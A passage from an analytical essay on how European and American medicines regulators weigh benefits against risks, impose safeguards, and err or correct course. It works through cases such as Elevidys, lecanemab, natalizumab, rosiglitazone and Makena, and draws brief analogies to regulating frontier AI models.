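| Original case, small trial | 120 (−39 to 279) | 30 (6 to 88) | 4, but possibly none |

In the second and third rows the pill still prevents 30% of strokes, but without it the high-risk group would have 1,000 strokes per 10,000 patients and the low-risk group would have 100. Bleeding is equally common in both groups because the pill causes it. Among low-risk patients the pill kills one person for each stroke it prevents, so a regulator would refuse it for them but might well authorise it for high-risk patients.

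In the fourth row, an older pill already prevents 110 strokes and causes only 10 fatal bleeds. Patients who switched to the new pill would have 10 fewer strokes but 20 more deaths. In Europe, an authority cannot refuse the new pill merely because the older one exists, but it can ask what patients would get in return for the extra danger. For people who cannot take the older pill, the fair comparison is still with no treatment, and the first row applies.

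In the last row, the company has tested only 2,000 people. Forty of the 1,000 on placebo have a stroke, compared with 28 of the 1,000 on the pill, and three on the pill bleed to death. The best estimates are the same as in the large trial. But the confidence interval for strokes now runs from 39 extra to 279 prevented per 10,000 people treated, so the regulator cannot tell whether the pill prevents strokes.

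### Why there is no fixed exchange rate

A regulator could publish its value of *w*, and a value for every other pair of effects, and decide by arithmetic. Multicriteria decision analysis works roughly this way. Assessors score a medicine on each effect, weight each score by the effect's importance, and add up the results. *Vaccine Liability in the Light of Covid-19*, a legal article, reports that EMA began a three-year project on such methods in 2009. The project suggested a qualitative approach for most medicines and the weighted analysis for contentious ones, but EMA never made the weighted analysis compulsory, partly because of open questions about how to use it and communicate the results. A working group of EMA's committee had likewise recommended a "structured and mainly qualitative approach".

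There is a good argument for publishing the weight a regulator gives to each benefit and risk. Without published weights, two committees can read the same effects table, make no factual mistake and reach opposite conclusions, and a company cannot know beforehand how the regulator will decide its case. Published weights would also let critics see exactly where they disagree with the regulator.

A weight that is right for one decision is often wrong for the next. Strokes range from those with almost no lasting effect to those that leave someone unable to speak. A person of 85 may fear disability more than death, while a parent of small children may fear death more. Timing also matters, because a drug may cause harm within weeks but take years to bring benefits. Companies can run studies that ask patients which trade-offs they would accept, and the FDA considers these, but they cannot make up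 for missing evidence that a drug works. The agency also treats any combined score as only one input to its decision. This seems sensible, but regulators could more often state, as the invented example does, how much worse one effect would have to be than another to change the decision.

### When the harm is too great, and when the benefit is unproven

A regulator can accept that a medicine works and still refuse it because it does too much harm. The committee took this view in its first opinion on the Alzheimer's drug Kisunla. The company may still get approval by restricting the medicine to patients who face less risk, as Kisunla's maker did.

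If nobody has shown that a medicine works, the regulator has no proven benefit to weigh against its risks, and even a modest risk is too much. A warning or a patient register does not help, because neither makes the drug more effective, so the company needs new evidence that it works. The same may be true of a frontier model, whose benefits are harder to measure than a drug's.

Elevidys (delandistrogene moxeparvovec), a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, did not win approval in Europe because its benefit was unproven. Patients with the disease lack working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Elevidys uses a virus to carry genetic material for a shortened version of dystrophin into the muscles. It is given as a single infusion, which cannot be reversed if it does not help.

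In the main trial, 125 children aged four to seven who could walk received either Elevidys or a placebo. The primary endpoint, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test, was the change over 12 months on a scale of movement abilities from 0 to 34. The scale covers 17 tasks such as standing on one leg and getting up from the floor. Both groups improved. According to EMA's *Elevidys*, the difference between them was 0.65 points and could have been due to chance. Many treated children produced the shortened dystrophin, but the committee could not link the amount to better movement. It also did not find the benefit proven in a subgroup that seemed to respond better.

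Roche had applied for a conditional authorisation, which the EU can give to medicines for unmet needs on less complete data than usual. The committee gave a negative opinion on 24 July 2025, and the Commission refused the authorisation on 24 September. In the same year, however, the committee was willing to accept incomplete data from another applicant. EMA reports that the committee recommended conditional approval of Duvyzat, another Duchenne drug, for patients aged six and over who can walk.

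By then, two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. BioPharma Dive noted that the committee did not mention safety when it explained its opinion. The refusal would therefore have made sense even if no one had died.

Roche disagreed with the committee, pointing to improvements on secondary endpoints (the other outcomes the trial measured) and to longer-term data pooled from several trials. It told BioSpace that it considered the therapy's benefits to outweigh its risks in patients who can walk. Sarepta, the American company that developed the therapy, had earlier announced "robust, statistically significant results" on all the key secondary endpoints. Progress Educational Trust's *Gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy under review in Europe* contrasts that announcement with the trial results published later.

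A trial that measures many things will often find a favourable difference somewhere by luck, which is why researchers name a primary endpoint beforehand and why the committee's reading is the safer one. Elevidys may still work, because Duchenne progresses over years and a one-year trial in 125 children could miss a slow or small benefit. Under the European rules, the consequences of that uncertainty fall on the company and, unavoidably, on any children the therapy would have helped.

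The FDA took the opposite risk and approved Elevidys. Its first approval, in June 2023, covered four- and five-year-olds who could walk, and was based on the shortened dystrophin in their muscles. In June 2024, after the main trial had missed its primary endpoint, the agency extended the approval to older patients and to those who could no longer walk. Peter Marks, then head of the agency's centre for biological products, overruled staff reviewers to extend it. Both teenagers who died were among the patients who could no longer walk.

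After the deaths, Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who cannot walk. In November 2025 the FDA removed these patients from the indication, leaving only those aged four and over who can walk, and added its most prominent type of warning, for fatal liver injury. The FDA advises weekly liver tests for at least three months after the infusion, and is requiring Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year to measure the risk to the liver. Elevidys was still on the American market in July 2026, but its sales were falling and competitors were emerging, according to Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*.

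### Whose benefits and risks count

The regulator looks mainly at the people who will take the medicine as a group. The FDA will refuse a drug that would do more harm than good across the group if no one can tell in advance which patients would benefit. It will do so even if some of those patients want to take the chance. If a test can identify the patients who would benefit, the agency can approve the drug for them alone. This rule can be hard on a patient who has run out of options, since he may be rational in wanting a drug that the regulator is right to refuse to everyone like him.

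The assessment covers people other than the patient only in particular cases. For vaccines and treatments for infectious diseases, the FDA considers the risk of passing the infection on. For opioid painkillers, it considers misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among people who were never prescribed them, such as a patient's children or someone who buys them on the street. Congress recognised in 2018 that the agency may consider such harms for controlled substances generally. The FDA could in principle refuse an opioid that relieves pain well and safely in patients who take it as directed, because of the harm the rest of the supply could cause.

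Antibiotics are the clearest European case of a regulator considering harm to people other than the patient, because each use helps resistant bacteria spread and so makes the drug slightly less useful to everyone else. In 2025 the EMA recommended removing some of the approved uses of azithromycin, a common antibiotic, partly to limit resistance. The new environmental ground for refusal will further widen the range of harms that regulators consider when it takes effect.

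These are still additions to a benefit-risk balance that regulators built around patients, who may benefit from the medicine and can usually decline it. Neither the EMA's table nor the FDA's grid has a row for the company's profits or for a country's lead over its rivals, although both concerns come up quickly when a government considers withholding an AI model.

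## Does a regulator try further safeguards before it refuses?

A medicines regulator normally looks for conditions under which a medicine's benefits would outweigh its risks, and it refuses the medicine if it finds none that would work. It stops looking early only if nobody has shown that the medicine works, as with Elevidys in Europe. The common contrast between medicines regulators, who refuse products, and safety regulators, who make dangerous activities safer, is therefore misleading about medicines.

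### Risk management plans in Europe

A company that applies for a marketing authorisation in the EU must submit a risk management plan. According to EMA's *Risk management plans*, the plan describes the medicine's known safety problems, how the company will prevent or reduce them, what further studies it plans, and how it will measure whether its safeguards work.

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module XVI* (2024) divides risk minimisation measures into routine and additional ones. Routine measures include information for doctors, the patient leaflet, the label, the pack size and rules on who may prescribe. If these are not enough, the authority can require additional measures, such as a checklist for doctors, a card for the patient to carry, or a system that controls who gets the medicine, and can make authorisation conditional on them. The measures are meant to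 keep the benefit-risk balance positive. If a medicine is acceptable only with regular blood tests, the company has to plan for the tests as well as supply the medicine.

Companies may also have to study whether their safeguards work. They can check whether doctors received and understood the material, whether doctors changed what they did, and whether fewer patients came to harm. These are separate questions, since a doctor can understand a warning and still ignore it. The results can also lead a regulator to ease its conditions. In 2025 EMA recommended less frequent blood tests for patients on clozapine, an antipsychotic, because new evidence showed that the risk of a dangerous fall in white blood cells drops markedly over time.

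### The American REMS

The FDA relies on the prescribing information alone for most drugs. Since 2007 it has also been able to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) if a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development, Second Edition*, a handbook from a professional society for regulatory staff, traces the demand for tighter control partly to two drugs linked to heart attacks, one that had left the market in 2004 and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone.

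Some REMS require little more than a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The stricter ones contain "elements to assure safe use", through which the FDA can require special training for prescribers or certification for pharmacies. It can confine a drug to hospitals or require a test result before a pharmacist dispenses it. It can also require doctors to monitor every patient or enter each one in a register.

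The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* lets the FDA impose these elements on an effective drug with a serious side effect if the drug "can be approved only if, or would be withdrawn unless" they are in place. The strictest safeguards are therefore an alternative to refusal. The company must normally report on how well its strategy is working after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year, and the FDA can demand changes at any time.

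FDA's *REMS* (2019), a guidance document, explains how the agency decides whether a drug needs a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. The agency weighs several factors, and no single one determines the decision. It considers how serious the side effects are, how often the same problems occur in similar people who do not take the drug, how serious the disease is, and how much the drug helps. It also considers how long patients will take the drug, how many are likely to use it, and whether its active ingredient is new.

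The safeguard depends on the kind of harm. If a drug can cause liver damage that reverses when the patient stops taking it, the FDA may require regular blood tests so that doctors can stop treatment in time. If the harm is permanent and hard to prevent, the agency may require trained prescribers to discuss the risk with each patient and record that the patient understood. The discussion doesn't make the drug safer for people who decide to take it, and it is a reasonable safeguard only because the patient who accepts the risk also bears it.

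### The order of decision

Neither European nor American law lays down a fixed sequence of questions, and reviewers go back and forth between them. But the guidance and the cases fit this order:

1. Has the company shown that the medicine has a benefit? If not, the regulator refuses it.
2. What are the risks, and do the benefits outweigh them with ordinary labelling? If they do, the regulator can approve the medicine.
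3. If they do not, could conditions restore the balance, for example a narrower indication, a test before treatment or restricted supply?
4. Would doctors, pharmacists and patients follow those conditions?
5. If no conditions would be both sufficient and followed, the regulator refuses the medicine, or suspends or withdraws it if it is already on sale.

According to the FDA guidance, if the agency believes that a drug's risks would exceed its benefits even with a REMS, it will not approve the drug, and it may seek withdrawal of one already on the market.

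The answer to the fourth question can decide a case by itself, as the invented stroke pill from the previous section shows. For every 10,000 patients, the pill prevents 120 strokes and causes 30 fatal bleeds, or one bleed for every four strokes prevented. A regulator who thinks a fatal bleed is as bad as six strokes would refuse it. Suppose a genetic test can identify 1,000 of these patients who together suffer 20 of the 30 bleeds and benefit no more than the rest. If doctors withhold the pill from all 1,000, it prevents 108 strokes and causes 10 bleeds. That is nearly 11 strokes prevented per bleed, so the regulator would approve it.

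If doctors exclude only half of the high-risk patients, the pill prevents 114 strokes and causes 20 bleeds. The ratio falls to 5.7, and the regulator would refuse the pill again. If doctors exclude a share *a* of high-risk patients, the pill prevents 120 − 12*a* strokes and causes 30 − 20*a* bleeds. This regulator would approve it only if 120 − 12*a* is greater than 6 × (30 − 20*a*), which requires *a* to be above about 0.56. Even an accurate test could therefore justify approval only if doctors used it to exclude more than about 56% of high-risk patients.

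### Lecanemab and the narrower group

In January 2023 the Japanese company Eisai applied for European authorisation for lecanemab (brand name Leqembi), an antibody that removes the protein amyloid from the brains of people with early Alzheimer's disease. Patients receive it as an infusion every two weeks. The main trial followed 1,795 people for 18 months and measured their decline on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores mean worse dementia. Scores rose by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo (EMA, 2024).

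The drug also caused swelling and small bleeds in the brain. Most patients with these changes had no symptoms and learned of them only from a scan, but a few had seizures or large bleeds. The risk was highest in people with two copies of the gene variant ApoE4, the same variant that later limited the use of Kisunla.

Eisai proposed to manage the risk with brain scans, guidance for doctors and a card for patients. EMA put the plan to an advisory group of neurologists and patient representatives, who thought most of the measures would be hard to carry out in ordinary practice. EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024) records their view that the scanning schedule, at least four scans in 14 months, might be impractical in many countries.

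They were also worried about strokes. The usual emergency treatment is a drug that dissolves blood clots, and it can cause severe bleeding in someone taking lecanemab. One patient in the trial's extension phase had died after receiving it. A person with Alzheimer's who is having a stroke may be unable to tell the emergency doctor that they take lecanemab, and may not have the card with them.

The experts wanted to exclude patients with two copies of the variant. They also agreed that the drug's effect was too small to matter to patients, because studies of the scale put the smallest meaningful difference at one point or more.

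On 25 July 2024 the CHMP recommended refusal by consensus. It found that the company had not sufficiently shown that the drug was safe and that its small effect did not outweigh the danger. Because of these concerns, the CHMP also could not agree on a satisfactory risk management plan.

Eisai asked for a re-examination. After preliminary feedback, it narrowed its request to patients with one copy of the variant or none, which excluded 274 trial participants from the analysis. The table compares the whole trial with the narrower group.

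| After 18 months | All patients: lecanemab | All patients: placebo | One copy or none: lecanemab | One copy or none: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain swelling | 12.6% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Small bleeds in the brain | 16.9% | 8.9% | 12.9% | 6.8% |
| Bleeds larger than 1 cm | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Average rise in dementia score | 1.21 | 1.66 | 1.22 | 1.75 |

On 14 November 2024 the committee recommended authorisation for the narrower group, this time by a majority. EMA (2024) lists the conditions. Patients need a scan before they start and again before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses. Eisai must train doctors, study the side effects and set up a register of patients across the EU. Under a controlled access programme, doctors must register, then enter each patient's genetic result and scan in a central system before the first infusion. The committee also barred lecanemab for patients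 taking drugs to prevent blood clots.

Sixteen members signed a dissent. They accepted that the access programme might help doctors choose the right patients and warn them, but argued that it "does not change the risks seen with lecanemab". Even with every safeguard, some patients in the narrower group would have serious bleeds, and a few might die. The dissenters added that the planned register would record harm without reducing it. This objection applies to many proposed safeguards, because monitoring reduces harm only if someone can act on the results in time.

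The narrower indication excluded a group at unusually high risk. People with two copies made up 16% of those who received lecanemab in the trial, but 41% of those who had swelling. Yet the restriction removed less than a third of the added risk. Compared with placebo, the drug caused swelling in an extra 10.9% of all patients and an extra 7.6% of the narrower group.

The new conditions therefore explain only part of the committee's change of mind. The majority also now considered the benefit meaningful for patients, although the advisory group had said the opposite in the summer. And it accepted a schedule that still required four scans, leaving patients to weigh that burden when deciding whether to have the treatment.

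Before deciding, the Commission asked the committee to look at safety information that had emerged since November, and to say whether the risk minimisation measures were worded clearly enough for people to apply them correctly. The committee replied in February 2025 that its opinion could stand, and the Commission authorised lecanemab that April.

### Natalizumab and its return to the market

The FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri), an antibody for relapsing multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Three months later its manufacturer withdrew it because three patients in clinical trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a serious viral brain infection that killed two of them.

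The company then checked the other trial patients for signs of the infection. The results suggested a risk of about one in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment, but with only three cases the true figure could have been several times higher or lower. In the main trial, natalizumab had cut relapses by about two thirds. Before an advisory meeting in March 2006, FDA staff wrote that it was "unclear for which patients the risk-benefit profile would be acceptable", according to Psychiatric Times. All 12 advisers nevertheless voted to bring the drug back, though five opposed its use as a first treatment.

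The FDA allowed sales to resume on 5 June 2006. FDA's *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006) explains that patients were to take the drug alone, because too little was known about how other drugs that act on the immune system might affect the risk. The FDA meant it for people who had not responded well enough to other treatments or could not tolerate them. Doctors, infusion centres and pharmacies could handle the drug only if they joined a restricted programme called TOUCH. Katz, from the FDA's neurology division, later said the programme was meant to make sure that patients and doctors understood the benefits and risks.

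The FDA did not expect these conditions to prevent every infection. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency acknowledged there would be more deaths, and that an official called such a return to the market very rare. The conditions kept the drug away from people who had safer choices and helped doctors spot infections early. For the remaining patients, the FDA judged that a severe disease justified a small risk of death.

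The risk became easier to manage in 2012, when the FDA cleared a blood test for past exposure to the virus that causes PML. Doctors could then tell which patients faced the greatest danger. The test wasn't available in 2006, when the agency had to decide whether the cruder safeguards were good enough.

### Hydroxyethyl starch and the ignored restrictions

Hydroxyethyl starch solutions are infusions that restore blood volume after sudden, heavy blood loss. They can cause kidney injury and death in some of the sickest patients, including those with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After two reviews in 2013, European regulators told doctors not to use the solutions in these patients.

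Many doctors did so anyway. The Bulgarian Drug Agency's *PRAC recommends suspending hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion from the market* records that EMA's safety committee recommended the suspension in January 2018, after two studies of how the solutions were being used. The review ended later that year with tighter restrictions instead. Only accredited hospitals could use the solutions, and the staff who prescribed or gave them had to be trained. The product information carried new warnings. The manufacturers also had to study whether hospitals were following the rules, since EMA considered this "critical to ensure a positive benefit-risk balance".

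The study found that hospitals were still giving the solutions to patients who should not have had them. EMA's *Hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion recommended for suspension from the market* (2022) reports that in February 2022 the safety committee considered adding more conditions, but concluded that no feasible measure or combination of measures would sufficiently protect patients. The committee recommended suspension, a majority of national authorities agreed, and the Commission made the decision binding on 24 May. Member states could delay the suspension by up to 18 months if public health required it.

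The regulators had not found that the solutions were unacceptable for every patient. Those who were bleeding heavily and had healthy kidneys might still have benefited, but they lost access because hospitals could not reliably keep the solutions away from other patients. Suspending the solutions seems right, particularly as other treatments were available, but the decision came late. Nine years passed between the first restrictions and the suspension, and four between the safety committee's first recommendation to suspend and the final decision. Throughout, some hospitals kept giving the solutions to patients whom the rules were supposed to protect.

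Regulators learned from studies of hospital practice that the 2013 restrictions had failed, and later that the 2018 ones had too. The same kind of check would be useful if a developer released a frontier model on the condition that customers use it only for approved purposes, because the developer would otherwise be relying on the customers' promise to comply.

### How far the search for safeguards goes

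A regulator does not have to try every imaginable safeguard before it refuses a medicine. It could make many dangerous drugs acceptable by requiring constant observation in hospital, but few patients would agree and no health service could afford it. American law requires the elements of a REMS (risk evaluation and mitigation strategy) to be proportionate to the risk and not unduly burdensome for patients, especially those who are seriously ill or live far from medical care. The elements must also fit existing drug distribution systems as far as practicable.

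British workplace law also limits the safeguards it requires, since an employer need not add a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Both systems therefore reach a point where no more safeguards are added, but the usual result differs if a serious risk remains. An employer who has done everything reasonably practicable can normally carry on working, whereas a company cannot sell a medicine that still does more harm than good.

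A medicines regulator does not have to design the safeguards for the company. When the EMA's committee first decided against lecanemab, its experts had already suggested excluding patients with two copies of ApoE4, but Eisai was still asking to treat everyone with early Alzheimer's. The committee had a narrower proposal to judge only after Eisai reduced its request. Regulators do give hints, as Eisai's case shows, but an applicant that ignores them risks a refusal that a narrower application might have avoided.

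### Rosiglitazone and the two regulators

Two regulators can read largely the same evidence and disagree about whether a workable condition exists, as happened in 2010 with rosiglitazone (Avandia), a GlaxoSmithKline drug that lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes.

In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, combined the results of 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone than in the comparison groups. The margin of error was wide, from an increase of 3% to one of 98%. Two years later a large trial called RECORD found no overall rise in deaths and hospital admissions from heart disease and stroke. Critics distrusted it because both doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could have affected how they reported heart problems.

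An FDA advisory panel split over the drug in July 2010. Of its 33 members, 12 wanted it off the market, 10 wanted restrictions on its use, 7 wanted only stronger warnings, 3 wanted no change and 1 abstained.

On 23 September 2010 the EMA recommended suspending rosiglitazone. Europe had already restricted the drug's use, and the CHMP could not identify any further measure that would reduce the risk to the heart. The FDA announced the same day that it would keep the drug on sale under a REMS. New patients could have it only if other medicines did not control their blood sugar and they could not take pioglitazone, the closest alternative. Existing patients could continue if the drug was helping them and they accepted the risk.

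The FDA's conditions limited rosiglitazone to patients who had more to gain from it, because they had run out of other options or were already doing well on it. The conditions did not make the drug any safer for the heart. The European committee had looked for a way to lower the risk and found none. It could also have improved the benefit-risk balance by restricting the drug as the FDA did, but it apparently did not think that the remaining patients would gain enough.

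The FDA also ordered an independent re-examination of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University went back to the patients' records and largely confirmed the original result. In November 2013 the agency announced that it would lift most of the restrictions, and in December 2015, when few Americans were still taking the drug, it ended the REMS.

The evidence that changed the FDA's mind came from re-examining an old trial, not from the restricted sales, so European regulators could have considered it too. But the terms of the suspension left it to the company to produce convincing data identifying patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. Rosiglitazone never returned to the European market.

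## How often is the decision wrong, and how quickly is it corrected?

A medicines regulator can approve a product that is useless or harmful, or it can refuse or delay one that would have helped. Statisticians call approving a drug that does not work a Type I error, and rejecting one that does a Type II error. With a trial of a given size, a regulator can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. It could avoid wrong approvals altogether by rejecting every drug, as Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) note in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

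Wrong approvals are easier to see than wrong refusals. Thousands of families knew that thalidomide had injured their children. When a good drug arrives two years late, some patients die of their disease while they wait, but no one can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Economists have often concluded that officials will be too cautious, because the public blames them only for the deaths it can see.

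*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) also gives reasons to expect the opposite. An agency can point to the number of drugs it approves each year, while side effects may take years to discover. Companies and patient groups press for approval, and nobody observes the harm that a refusal prevented.

### Drugs that came late or not at all

The best-known argument that regulators are too cautious comes from a 1973 article by the economist Sam Peltzman on the 1962 US law that required proof that a drug works. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall Peltzman blamed on the law. He weighed the value of the lost drugs against the money patients saved by not buying ineffective ones, and concluded that the law had cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

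William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain over roughly the same years and found that many medicines reached British patients first and that some never reached Americans. The delay became known as the drug lag.

Critics answered that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that a simple count gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough. Henry Grabowski and colleagues estimated in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, where the rules were lighter. That leaves a factor of about two, still a large effect, to attribute to the stricter American rules.

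Wardell also estimated that practolol, a heart drug unavailable in the United States, would have saved about 10,000 American lives a year. In Britain, practolol damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients, and its maker withdrew the tablets in 1975. Other drugs in the same class turned out to save lives after a heart attack. American caution about the class probably led to avoidable deaths, but it spared Americans the injuries from practolol.

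The FDA no longer lags behind Europe. In 1992 companies began paying it fees in return for faster decisions, and Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that its first review of a new medicine took a median of 303 days, compared with 366 at the EMA. Refusal still typically delays a drug that the FDA later approves by more than a year. Companies spend some of that time producing evidence that was really missing, so not all of the delay should be counted as the regulator's error.

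A wrong refusal may also never be discovered, because a company has little reason to keep studying a drug it cannot sell. Rosiglitazone stayed off the European market even after the evidence against it had weakened.

### Safety problems after approval

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If 500 of those patients take the drug, there is a 61% chance that none of them will have a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

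In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues measured how much such trials miss. They followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. About 32% of the medicines had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals (HealthDay, 2017).

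The 32% includes new warnings, which often let a useful drug stay on sale with better instructions, so it is not an error rate. Only three of the 222 medicines, or 1.4%, left the market for safety reasons, but that figure understates wrong approvals because it leaves out medicines that turned out not to work and any harm that nobody traced to the drug.

These discoveries take a long time. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an older finding that half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Over 25 years, a drug had a 20% chance of getting such a warning or leaving the market.

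Drugs that the FDA approves on early evidence have more safety problems after approval. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease because of a promising sign, such as a shrinking tumour, while it finishes the trials that should confirm a real benefit. In Downing's study, these drugs had 2.2 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took some later safety action on 69% of them, the first after a median of 2.2 years. That figure includes routine additions to the label, so it can't be compared directly with Downing's 32%. Six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

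### Approvals made in a hurry

The fees that ended the drug lag came with deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline ran into serious trouble, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter replied that the agency's own records had mistakes too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

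In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined a 2012 follow-up study. Using what they considered clean data and allowing for other likely causes, they found no robust or statistically significant link between near-deadline approval and safety events. Downing's group, using a partly different set of drugs, later found that near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other approvals.

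The link is probably real, but speed alone does not explain it. According to *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events. Most likely, straightforward drugs get through review quickly, while hard cases take until the deadline, when reviewers have to decide without investigating their remaining doubts as they otherwise would have.

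Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern around dates with no legal deadline. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19% of approvals came in December, compared with an average of about 7% in each other month. In American and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than comparable drugs, although the American result was only borderline significant. Drugs that were merely due for a decision in December did no worse than others, which suggests that companies did not cause the difference by timing weak applications for the end of the year.

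The researchers estimate that hurried December approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. To get the lower figure, they assumed 77 December approvals a year and 1,200 side-effect reports per drug, treated 20% of those reports as excess, and assumed that 7.6% of the excess were deaths. This figure is rough because a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible. The researchers also could not measure how many patients the December drugs helped. They accept that if regulators are generally too cautious, hurried approvals might even do more good than harm.

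### How strict should the test be?

In a conventional trial, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the company enrols enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace these numbers to quality checks in manufacturing. They propose choosing the numbers based on how much each type of error harms patients.

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates the trial size and pass mark that minimize the expected harm to patients, both in the trial and afterwards. It counts the side effects of a useless drug and the harm of going without a good one, which depends on how severe the disease is, and weights each by its probability. The resulting acceptable chance of approving a useless drug is between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate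 cancer. An earlier version of the paper, from 2015, gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver.

The invented example below shows the effect of the looser standard when companies test 1,000 drugs in trials of the same size.

| Of 1,000 drugs tested | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 work; 2.5% standard | 13 | 100 |
| 500 work; 27.8% standard | 139 | 7 |
| 100 work; 2.5% standard | 23 | 20 |
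| 100 work; 27.8% standard | 250 | 1 |

For dying patients with no other treatment, 126 extra useless drugs may be a fair price for 93 extra good ones. If only 100 drugs in 1,000 work, the looser standard saves 19 good drugs, and more than two thirds of everything on the market is useless. (When the FDA asks for two successful trials, its standard is stricter than the table suggests. A useless drug would pass both only once in 1,600 attempts.)

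A looser standard can also encourage companies to test worthless drugs. If a trial costs *C* and an approved drug earns *R*, a company can expect to profit from testing a worthless drug when the drug's chance of passing by luck is greater than *C/R*. When the chance is that high, nearly every approved drug could be useless, according to *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), which recommends limiting it to about a quarter of *C/R*. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses $200 million as the cost of a trial. At that cost, and with a standard that passes 27.8% of worthless drugs, a company could expect to profit from testing one whenever approval was worth more than about $720 million.

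This weakens the case for a very loose standard, even for deadly diseases. It supports some variation, and *Sharp Results* suggests that the FDA might relax its standard for less lucrative drugs. The agency has become slightly more flexible. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the FDA's 2026 draft guidance on these methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, would let some companies agree on a design with no fixed tie to the usual false-positive rate.

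### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. Its first large trial had 463 participants. According to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate*, 36.3% of the women who received Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 on condition that the company run a second trial to confirm the benefit.

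The results came in 2019, three years late. Among 1,708 women, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Babies in the Makena group were no healthier either. The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that year, and its drug centre proposed it in 2020.

The company asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug, according to BioSpace's *FDA Adcomm Votes 14-1 to Pull Covis' Makena from the Market*. Covis, which by then owned Makena, argued that the second trial had enrolled a different kind of patient and was too small to detect a benefit among them. The argument had some merit, since premature birth had been unusually common in the first trial's placebo group. But it only justified running a third trial,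 and the drug had already been sold for 11 years on evidence from a single trial.

The FDA ended Makena's approval in April 2023 because the drug was "no longer shown to be effective" and its benefits did not outweigh its risks. Fortune (2023) lists blood clots, depression and allergic reactions among those risks. Fortune also reports that the FDA had never before had to force a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data, because other companies had agreed to withdraw theirs. More than 310,000 women had received Makena, at $855 a shot, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*.

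The FDA took four years to remove a drug after the trial meant to confirm its benefit had failed. A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales, or to concede when the trial fails. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that confirmatory trials be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawing that approval.

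### Oxbryta

The EU authorised Oxbryta in February 2022 for people aged 12 and over with sickle cell disease, which destroys red blood cells and causes attacks of severe pain. The main trial measured haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. About half of the patients on the authorised dose had a substantial rise, compared with 7% on placebo. The trial had not shown that the drug reduced the number of pain attacks.

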